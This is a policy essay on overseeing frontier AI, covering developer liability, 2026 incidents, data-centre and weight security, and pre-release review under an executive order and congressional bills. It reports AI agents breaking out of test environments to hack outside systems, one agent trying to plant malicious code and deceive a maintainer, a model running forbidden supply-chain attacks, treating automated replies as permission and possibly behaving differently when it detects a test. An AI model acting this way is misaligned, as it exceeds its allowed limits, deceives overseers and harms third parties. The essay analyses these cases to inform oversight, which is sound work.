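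The share of the costs that an AI developer actually bears is hard to estimate, but it can be very small. After the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, some British pension and benefit services were offline for more than 48 hours and the department brought in 600 extra people to answer its helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Taxpayers and claimants bore those costs. The government hasn't publicly identified the AI tools, so it can't seek payment from any developer.

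The externality remains even if the possible loss is large enough to reach the developer too. The Associated Press reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, last year put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. AI executives would suffer in a catastrophe like everybody else, but they collect a far larger share of the gains if things go well. A gamble that is acceptable to them can therefore be bad for the public.

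The main objection is that liability and insurance could correct this without a regulator. If courts made a developer pay for all the damage its model caused, *s* would be 1 and the developer in the example would choose the extra month on its own. An insurer with its own money at stake would have reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge careless companies more. This approach has an advantage over regulation because no official has to know beforehand which precautions are best. It also puts little burden on developers of harmless models.

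However, liability works only if a court can trace the damage to a developer that can pay. Hugging Face could name the company whose agents had broken into its systems. But a victim of an ARTEX attack would have to sue over a free program that an unknown person had connected to one or more models, quite possibly Chinese ones.

Very large losses are a problem even when the culprit is known. Suppose an attack did $500 billion in damage and the developer's assets and insurance came to $50 billion. Even if a court held the developer liable for all of it, victims could collect only a tenth, so *s* would be back at 10 percent in the kind of disaster that makes AI a national-security question. Insurers also base their prices on past claims, and there have been none from AI catastrophes so far. Their policies commonly exclude acts of war. And if a foreign intelligence service uses a model to find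 weak points in the power grid for a future conflict, nobody has yet suffered a loss to sue over.

Liability therefore looks adequate for ordinary, traceable damage but weak for the harms that matter most to national security. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but requiring it would itself be a form of government oversight.

### What companies do unaided

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach of its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents responsible had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened. The delay showed that a leading developer could lose track of what its own agents were doing to someone else's systems. This is more worrying than the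 models' ability to hack, which cannot have surprised OpenAI much because the test was meant to measure it.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests. A set-up mistake had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the open internet. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part in a test, and one belonged to an allied government.

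AISI, a public body with nothing to sell, made a similar mistake, so commercial pressure does not fully explain these failures. According to its *Incident Report*, agents it was testing in late July took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, stopped all the runs within an hour, and has found no resulting harm. It concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A private security tester has also reported unauthorised actions, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report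 more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

The summer's incidents look more like a shared failure to keep up with the models than like companies knowingly putting profit before safety. They are still a good argument for binding rules on how to contain a model during testing, but they don't show that the rules should apply only to companies.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence about incentives. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the new version dropped the pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable defence of the change is that the public may be no safer if the more careful developer stops and a less careful one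 takes its place.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a rival would win over so many customers during the extra month of safeguard work that the delay cost the developer $200 million instead of $60 million. Even a developer that bore the entire loss would now release the model without the extra work, because the work saves only $150 million. Yet most of the additional $140 million isn't a loss to society, since the rival gains what the developer loses. If a law made both companies do the same month of work, neither would lose customers to the other and the cost would fall back towards $60 million. This is the best argument for a common rule over individual promises. The Chinese laboratories matter most to this argument, since they could take the customers without being subject to the rule.

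Defenders of self-regulation point out that companies disclosed many of the incidents themselves. Anthropic reported its three breaches, and OpenAI published an account of what its model had done during AISI's test. OpenAI also rated its flagship model Critical, delayed parts of its development and release, and paused some training for two weeks. Defenders argue that a company determined to hide its problems would have done none of this, and that harsh penalties for admitting an incident could make companies less open.

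But a company can disclose only what it notices. In the most serious case, the victim disclosed the incident before the company did. The public record contains only incidents that somebody chose to report, so it can't show how many went unreported.

A company's own tests can also give false comfort. In September, OpenAI described Astra as its "most aligned model to date", partly because of a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI published results from a different simulation, in which Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, even though the target was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and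 GPT-5.5 in none.

AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such behaviour, and Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. The two results are compatible, because a model that behaves well in one situation can misbehave in another. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's results would have judged Astra too favourably.

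Company safety work clearly has some value, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust, and that problem may get worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do.

### What the government can add

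Intelligence agencies can learn which foreign groups are attacking which networks and what tools they use. Much of this information is classified, so agencies can't simply hand it to a developer whose staff lack security clearances, but they can use it to test a model against the attacks that adversaries are preparing. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who has introduced a bill for compulsory reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace the government.

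Clearances probably matter most for weapons. A tester cannot tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is right without knowing the right answer, which may be secret. The government and AI developers also seem to need better ways to exchange information. In September, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked for formal discussions between the National Security Council and AI developers about threats from AI (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). His request suggests that such talks were not already routine.

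The government's other advantage is legal authority. Congress can give officials the power to demand a developer's records, order it to stop a dangerous test or prosecute a hacker, none of which a competing developer can do.

Skill at testing is a weaker argument for government involvement, because private companies have it too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and succeeded in about half of its attempts. OpenAI credits the team's mix of expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents, but private firms such as SpecterOps and Irregular employ people with related skills. If developers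 only need a competent outsider to check their work, a law could require them to hire a private auditor. Government testing is worthwhile mainly where the test depends on secret knowledge.

Critics reply that governments misuse AI as well, and one of their examples is the British department that suffered November's attack. In July 2025, the campaign groups Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch criticised its use of AI in deciding benefit claims. Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports that internal documents showed a statistically significant bias in a model used to assess the risk in almost a million requests for benefit advances a year. The department's analyses found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. It refused to publish details, saying that people could use them to exploit the benefits system.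 Officials could use that argument even more easily to withhold details of a classified test.

The NSA raises a more direct concern because it both spies on foreign networks and defends American ones. Early access to an AI model that can hack would help it do both. If the model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency's defenders would want the software's maker to fix it, but its spies would have a reason to keep the flaw secret.

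These are good reasons to limit the government's powers, though not to deny it any. A biased welfare model shows the danger of letting one department run a system, judge its fairness and decide what outsiders may know about it, but it does not show that officials are unable to test for hacking ability. Congress could reduce the danger by separating the people who test models from those who use them in operations, requiring testers to report flaws to software makers unless a senior official objects in writing, and letting cleared members of Congress see the results. Developers could also have a right to appeal to the courts. The risk of abuse grows with an official's power. One who must approve every release can ruin a company by failing to act, while one who only receives incident reports can do it limited harm.

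### The oversight that the evidence supports

Compulsory incident reporting has the strongest support. It directly addresses the government's dependence on what companies choose to reveal, without delaying releases. The rule would have to cover internal use and failed attempts as well as successful breaches, and provide a confidential channel for details that would help attackers. Even so, nobody would have learned of the Hugging Face attack through such reporting during the week when OpenAI was unaware of it.

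Developers need binding standards for isolating and monitoring models during training and testing. Systems under test caused the breaches at Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's case and the Medicare portal, so a review just before release could have come too late to prevent them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also treats monitoring and containment as necessary at every stage of training. The same standards should apply to AISI, CAISI and private testers, because they handle equally capable models and sometimes switch off the models' safeguards.

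There is also a good case for making independent testing of the most capable models mandatory. The cyber evidence is strong enough to justify it, and the conflicting assessments of Astra by OpenAI and AISI show why one set of tests is not enough. Private testers could do much of the work, while government staff with security clearances handle the parts that depend on intelligence or weapons knowledge. The testing should also cover biological risks, although the evidence of uplift is too thin to support restrictions by itself.

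Liability provides compensation years later, which is a poor remedy for an attack in progress, so the government also needs an emergency power to stop a system. This power would be useful mainly when a developer disputes the danger or fails to act. OpenAI would presumably have stopped its agents without an order if it had known what they were doing.

The four claims do not by themselves justify a licence for every frontier release. A regulator with a veto would need tests that predict real harm reasonably well. Current tests can overstate the danger by leaving out human defenders, or understate it when testers limit a model's computing budget or leave out a skilled human helper. A veto over American releases would do little to stop attackers who already use Chinese models. A licence limited to models with exceptional cyber abilities is easier to defend, but only if the harm it prevents outweighs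 the harm caused by delay.

Public ownership has the least support. It would give the government control of the models, but it would also make the government a developer with its own deadlines and secrets. AISI is already a public body, and its staff took three days to notice that its agents were acting outside their limits.

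## Securing the data centres

Rules for containing AI models are of little use if the data centre that houses the models is easy to attack. An attacker might destroy the data centre, cut off its power or cooling, copy the weights stored there, or tamper with a model so that it keeps running but gives wrong answers. In 2026, data centres became military targets in two wars.

### The strikes in the Gulf and Russia

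On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), this was the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

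AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, a second zone went down in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the outages affected some banks and that AWS conceded the damage in Bahrain was more than its system of zones could withstand.

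In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and taxi, payment and cloud services. The site at Sasovo, hit on 8 October, housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI model, according to Reuters's *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). A strike on 9 October disabled part of a site in the Kaluga region, and another on 11 October shut down a site in Vladimir that housed another supercomputer. Replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026).

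The Vladimir strike disrupted more than 80 services and damaged electrical substations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Banking apps and shops that relied on Yandex's cloud also had failures. The founder of a dating app with 8,000 users told Reuters that he could not reach the app's backup database because it was also stored in Yandex's cloud.

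Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to its other data centres, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*. AI training is harder to move, and Russia has had trouble buying advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Mint says the long-term effect on Russian AI is still uncertain.

These attacks are weaker evidence of the risk to data centres in Virginia or Texas, which are far from any current front line. The American Security Project thinks people in the United States are more likely than foreign states to physically attack sites there, and reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have already used homemade explosives against generators and other power equipment. A law requiring every data centre in Ohio to withstand a military drone would probably waste money. The danger to sites in the Gulf is obvious, and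 the UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project.

### Cooling, power and suppliers

An attacker can also shut down a data centre remotely. The chips produce so much heat that they have to stop when the cooling fails, and some may be damaged. Small industrial computers, many with weak security, control the pumps, valves and power switches. A data centre's cooling controls do much the same job as a supermarket's refrigeration controllers. In October 2026, attackers took over these controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw food away, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026).

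A data centre's weak point may be a utility that its operator doesn't control. Many large data centres get their water from municipal utilities or rural cooperatives that have very few IT staff. In 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its operators to run the system by hand. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In February 2024, CISA reported that China had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The victims were utilities and transport companies rather than AI data centres, but even a data centre with excellent security stops running if its utility fails and its backup runs out.

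An attack on a data centre can also harm the grid. A large site's demand for electricity depends on what its chips are doing, so an attacker who controls the job schedule can make demand jump or fall. The American Security Project puts the possible swing at more than 100 megawatts for a single site, enough to risk failures across connected networks. This is another externality, since the operator would bear only part of the loss.

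Attackers could also get in through suppliers. American companies buy components from Chinese manufacturers, including circuit boards, liquid-cooling parts and optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables. These components aren't necessarily sabotaged, but the buyer may be unable to check the software inside them. Federal rules also don't require background checks on everyone with access to an AI data centre. Cloud services used by federal agencies must meet physical security requirements, but those requirements don't apply to most infrastructure operators, which are private companies.

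### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without paying for the training, and can run it without the developer monitoring its use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

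According to the security company Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and identified 38 distinct methods of attack. They then defined five security levels, based on the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop at each.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
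| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states when the theft is a top priority |

The levels measure how well a site protects model weights from theft. A Level 5 site could still lose power, and the levels don't measure how well its roof would withstand a drone attack.

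The weights of a frontier model are very large, which helps the defender. Suppose they fill 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them out of the building in 27 minutes. If the operator physically limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying them would take about 18 days, and staff would have a good chance of noticing.

Such a low limit suits a site that only trains models, but a site that serves the public needs a higher one so that it can send out answers. If 100,000 people are each receiving 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the answers take up 160 megabits a second. A thief who could use that much capacity without anyone noticing would have the weights in about 28 hours. An unreleased model in a training centre is therefore easier to protect than a popular product. The limit does not stop an insider from carrying the weights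 out on a storage drive.

Developers don't publish an independently checked security level, so outsiders can only estimate it. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly Level 3. If that is right, they are prepared for organised criminals but not for a determined foreign intelligence service, the attacker that matters most to national security. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, outside the data centre's defences.

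Even Level 3 may be an overestimate. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. This fell far short of copying the model's weights, but it was still a failure to control access to one of the most dangerous models of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the big developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack truly independent audits. Without such an audit, a company's account of its own security is hard to check.

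Level 5 is more of a research goal than something a company can buy. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that goal into requirements for AI data centres. It cites government standards for rooms that hold classified information and for electromagnetic emissions, which a spy can sometimes read from outside. But hundreds of researchers need to work with a frontier model every day, and each restriction on their access slows them down.

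Even a perfectly secure building would not keep every secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal the ideas behind a model, such as a better training method. An employee can give away some of these ideas in a short conversation. A rival can also use what look like ordinary customer accounts to collect a better model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. But a rival with a stolen idea still has to train a model, so the weights are worth protecting first.

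### The draft federal standard and its gaps

In July, NIST published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft concluded that there were no established standards for securing AI data centres. It divides a site's computers into four zones and discusses more than a dozen kinds of threat. The table gives one example for each zone.

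| Zone | Its job | A threat | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trains and runs models | One customer reads data that another left in a shared chip's memory | Encryption that protects data even while the chip is using it |
| Storage | Holds training data and weights | A thief copies the weights or corrupts the data | Records of who has opened or changed each file |
| Access | Connects the site to the outside world | A rival copies a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions | Logging and screening of requests |
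| Management | Lets staff monitor and configure machines | An attacker takes over the small processor that controls a server remotely | A tamper-resistant chip that checks software before it runs |

The small processor in the last row, called a baseboard management controller, runs separately from the server's operating system. An attacker who controls it can switch the server off or alter the software that starts it. Some malicious code at this level survives even if the owner replaces the disks.

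Guo and Tomlinson also recommend "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program each time instead of trusting anything already inside the network. For some high-security sites, they suggest limiting the rate of traffic in and out, as in the example of the 2-terabyte model. They want a human to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

Shared data centres are harder to secure because the parties involved do not trust one another. The customer wants to keep its data private, the developer wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* limits its analysis to the simplest case, a site with one owner that is used only to train frontier models. A binding standard could sensibly begin with such sites too, because they hold valuable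 models and a single company would be responsible for compliance.

The draft covers the computers but deliberately leaves the fence, the building, power and cooling equipment, staff and most supplier questions to separate work. This is its largest gap. The draft would not have helped Amazon in Bahrain or prevented an attack like the one on the French refrigerators.

Private companies don't have to follow NIST's draft guidance on data centre security, but that may change for some of them without a new law. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts. If the same happens to the finished version, data centres that want government customers would have to follow it, though those that serve only private customers would not.

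Some existing rules are binding, but they mostly control who can own, supply or use a data centre. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign investor's stake, or a foreign purchase of land near certain military sites. A Justice Department programme restricts access to sensitive American data by listed countries and people connected with them. Export controls give operators a reason to find out who is really renting their advanced chips, and the Federal Communications Commission keeps a list of banned foreign equipment. A wholly American company with approved customers could comply with all these rules and still leave its cooling controls poorly protected.

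Senator Mark Warner's legislative package of July 2026 does little to secure data centres. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the package's data-centre bill, S. 5054, as a measure on disclosure and tax. Data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts would have to report their water and electricity use, their backup power and some details of their land. Negligent failures to report would carry fines of up to $50,000 a day, and knowing failures up to $100,000. The bill would also deny a valuable tax deduction to AI data centres that lacked a green-building certificate.

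The disclosure rules could help an attacker. Operators would have to tell two federal agencies how much backup power a site has and how much fuel it stores, and the agencies would publish much of the reported information every year. Those details would help someone planning to cut off a site's electricity estimate how long its generators could run. After the October strikes, Yandex removed the locations of data centres in four regions from its maps. Congress could keep Warner's figures on water and electricity use public, since neighbours mostly care about those, and give the details of backup power only to officials.

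### A seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector

Data centres fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, two of the 16 existing critical-infrastructure sectors. The American Security Project wants a seventeenth sector for AI data centres, while ARI wants one for the whole AI industry. At a House hearing in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles complained that it was not clear which agency would lead the response to an attack on a data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63 percent of the American data-centre market, according to ClearanceJobs, so a failure at any of them could affect many other industries at once.

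A designation would give the sector a lead agency and a regular forum where companies and officials share warnings. It would also make government help, much of it free, easier to get. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* mentions incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the company.

But it would not compel a company to improve its security. The American Security Project writes that a sector's lead agency can set minimum security requirements, but an agency can do this only where Congress has given it the authority. A president can name a lead agency by memorandum but cannot create new legal powers over private companies that way. ARI appears to recognise this limit, because it separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines.

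Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, doubts that the agencies would easily agree on a leader. CISA already manages eight sectors and is ARI's choice, but the Commerce and Treasury Departments have had more influence over AI policy under Trump. He also points to ANCHOR-CI, a programme that the Department of Homeland Security launched in July. It lets CISA's director call companies together quickly and add individual firms to existing sectors. The government could use it to bring in OpenAI or Anthropic without first defining an AI sector.

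Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington tends to call things critical without building the means to protect them. He said lawmakers "trade substance for ceremony" if CISA loses capacity while its responsibilities grow. A new sector needs people who understand cloud computing and can answer the phone during an attack. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, added that the existing 16 sectors vary widely in how well they work, so copying their structure doesn't guarantee success.

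The argument for designation is still reasonable. Designation would cost little and settle who is in charge, and companies might share more information with one agency they know than with several they don't. But data-centre companies already belong to the information-technology industry's threat-sharing group, so the gain would be smaller than the word "critical" suggests. If Congress wants better locks, background checks or protected cooling systems, it will have to require them by law.

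Britain has handled designation and legal duties separately. It designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave them closer contact with its security agencies and government support during a serious incident, but no new legal security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, would add those duties. As introduced, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage security risks and give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. Witnesses at a House hearing agreed that Congress should follow Britain's designations, MeriTalk reports. If Congress copied only the designation, it would leave out the legal duties on operators.

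### Who should pay for defence against states

The American Security Project estimates that AI data centres need $2 billion in additional cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion in additional computing. The defences would add 0.4 percent to the cost of the computing. The estimate may well be too low, especially if the defences are meant to stop foreign intelligence services, but even ten times as much would add only 4 percent.

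Companies should pay for protection against criminals, careless contractors and dishonest employees, as banks do, because this is a normal cost of owning something valuable. It is harder to decide who should pay for defence against a major state. A company cannot run its own air force or spy on foreign hackers, and keeping a powerful model from a hostile government benefits the public. But the weights belong to some of the richest companies in the world. If taxpayers paid for all the security, they would be protecting private profits, and the companies would have less reason to avoid dangerous locations.

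A sensible division is for the government to supply what only it can, such as intelligence, staff vetting and military protection, while the owner pays for the building and its equipment. If the government wants more security than a company would choose, it can pay for it through its contracts. A later RAND study describes this as one of four approaches, in which developers must meet a standard before the government authorises them to work for federal agencies. The other three are a standard that the government enforces, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help. Contracts would not affect a developer that didn't want federal business, so only the enforced standard covers everyone with a dangerous model. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest security level, which few companies are likely to attempt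 alone.

No legal framework sets out what the US government owes to an American-owned data centre in a war zone, according to the American Security Project. A company that builds in the Gulf should probably pay the extra cost of bunkers, backups and insurance, because otherwise taxpayers would be subsidising its choice of location.

Spare capacity can cost more than walls and guards. A company with *n* equal data centres that wants to carry its full load after losing any *k* of them needs *n* ÷ (*n* − *k*) times the capacity the load requires. With five sites and one loss, that is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, or 25 percent extra. Yandex had five data centres and suffered strikes on three within four days. If a company with five equal sites lost three, it would need 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times the normal capacity to carry its full load on the other two.

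Hardly any business would pay for that, and the government has no reason to require it for music streaming and taxi apps. It is much cheaper to decide beforehand which services must survive and reserve capacity for them. Hospitals and emergency services would come first.

Copying data is also far cheaper than duplicating a data centre. Infobae reports that AWS holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian government bodies, while Russia's rules on keeping data in the country make foreign backups harder for its companies. A copy abroad is good protection for hospital records in a war, but each copy of a frontier model's weights is another that could be stolen.

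### Security rules and construction

American developers are trying to build quickly, so a rule that delayed new data centres could deprive them of computing power they need to stay ahead. But most sites are currently held up for reasons other than security. The American Security Project describes limited power supply as the biggest constraint and cites an estimate that 60 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Local opposition also delays some projects.

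If a company has to wait two years for a grid connection, it can spend six of those months improving the design of its cooling controls without delaying its opening. If an inspector demanded the same changes after the building was finished, the opening would be delayed by six months. A published standard for new designs should therefore slow construction less than case-by-case approval at the end. It might save time if it replaced some of the overlapping rules that operators face today.

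Supplier rules are more likely to cause delays. If Congress banned Chinese circuit boards and optical transceivers before other manufacturers could make enough of them, finished buildings might stand empty for lack of parts. It would be safer to start by banning Chinese equipment that can shut a site down or give an outsider remote control, and to extend the ban as other suppliers expand.

Existing data centres would also need more time to change their buildings, power and cooling. An operator can tighten passwords and monitoring in a working data centre within weeks, but moving a cooling plant or separating two power supplies may mean closing part of the site. NIST has left buildings, power and cooling for later work, so companies are now building data centres without a federal standard for those features.

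## Review of models before release, voluntary and compulsory

Pre-release review lets officials examine a model before the developer sells access to it. A secure data centre protects a dangerous model from theft, but it does not stop the developer from selling access to anyone. The American review scheme is voluntary, but several members of Congress want to make review compulsory.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

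The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly build the classified benchmark. A developer can then ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting CISA and White House officials. The developer may ask during development, which could save time later, but the director has no deadline for answering.

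If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. In the White House text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", a selected group that gets the model ahead of the public. News reports often call this a review before release, which is slightly misleading.

The developer and the government choose these partners together. A bank or a water utility that gets the model early can use it to find security flaws in its software and patch them before criminals have an equally capable tool. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for flaws and decide which patches are most urgent.

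Suppose a bank gets the model three weeks before the public and uses it to find 200 serious flaws in its systems. If its staff can repair and test six a day, they will fix 90 in those 15 working days. Criminals who buy access on launch day can look for the other 110. The partner period may therefore improve security more than the government's 30-day period, but the order sets no minimum length for the partner period.

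Sharing an unreleased model is risky for the developer. The order provides for confidentiality, protection against dishonest insiders and limits on how officials use the model. But it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would need another law to sue under. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to get legal and technical assurances before sharing anything.

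Finally, a clause bars using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the NSA decided on day 20 that a model was too dangerous to release, the developer could still release it. However, the clause limits only the section of the order that contains it. The Commerce Department's export order to Anthropic that same month rested on separate powers.

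### The draft that Trump withdrew

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing when he called it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

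The clearest change, as Cooper and colleagues point out, was the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. A shorter period gives testers less time with each model, but in a voluntary scheme it may attract more developers. If ten developers would accept 30 days and only three would accept 90, the shorter period would let the government review models from seven more developers. No one knows how many developers would have refused 90 days.

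Even the scaled-back order was a sharp change for the administration. Bullock, writing for Lawfare, recalls that officials had spent months dismissing national-security worries about AI before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Around the time of the order, some officials were considering compulsory review like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before it can be sold.

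### Promises, auditors and an industry regulator

In mid-October, ten weeks after the deadline, the administration still had not published the framework. Reviews may have begun by then, since the NSA can test models against a classified benchmark without a public document. But developers who were not in talks with the government had no published rules to consult.

Companies have reasons to take part even though the order has no penalties. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that a developer that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity help or become a trusted partner. It would also look careless if its model later caused serious damage. These pressures work best on large American companies that want federal business, and have much less effect on small developers that give their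 model weights away.

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September added another voluntary layer of oversight, by safety auditors inside and outside the companies. Auditing is different from the NSA's review. An auditor can catch a company that skips its own safety tests, but is less likely to catch a dangerous model that passes all of them. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

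Leading AI companies have also proposed an industry-run regulator for frontier safety standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). King & Spalding cite reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and fines or expels those who break the rules. It has power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

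An AI version could hire at industry salaries and update its tests without waiting for Congress. But unless Congress made membership compulsory, a developer facing expulsion could leave and continue operating. Without a public supervisor, the largest companies could write lax rules for themselves, or rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The proposal's effectiveness therefore depends on the law behind it, but it may appeal to the industry largely because it could be adopted without one.

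### Bills that would compel review

Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office said a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" in its *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), released the day Trump signed the order. In November, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would check whether the model could help with hacking, and also with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the executive order's benchmark leaves out.

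The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

That last provision protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also allows models to be released without a full examination when the NSA lacks the capacity to finish in time. Suppose companies submit eight models in the same month and the agency can examine three every 30 days. Even if it extends every review, it will finish only six in time, and the other two will be released without a full examination. The bill would be safer if the agency could examine the most dangerous models first and release the others early.

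Before Mythos, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above a computing threshold, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. Developers could not have sold such a model without first submitting it for testing.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA certain models at least 21 days before release, along with the weights, configuration files and software needed to run them. The NSA would then offer nonbinding guidance, leaving the release decision to the developer. The bill covers any model that shows high performance on seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so. A board based at NIST would design the tests for deciding which models qualify, and NIST would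 keep a public register of those models.

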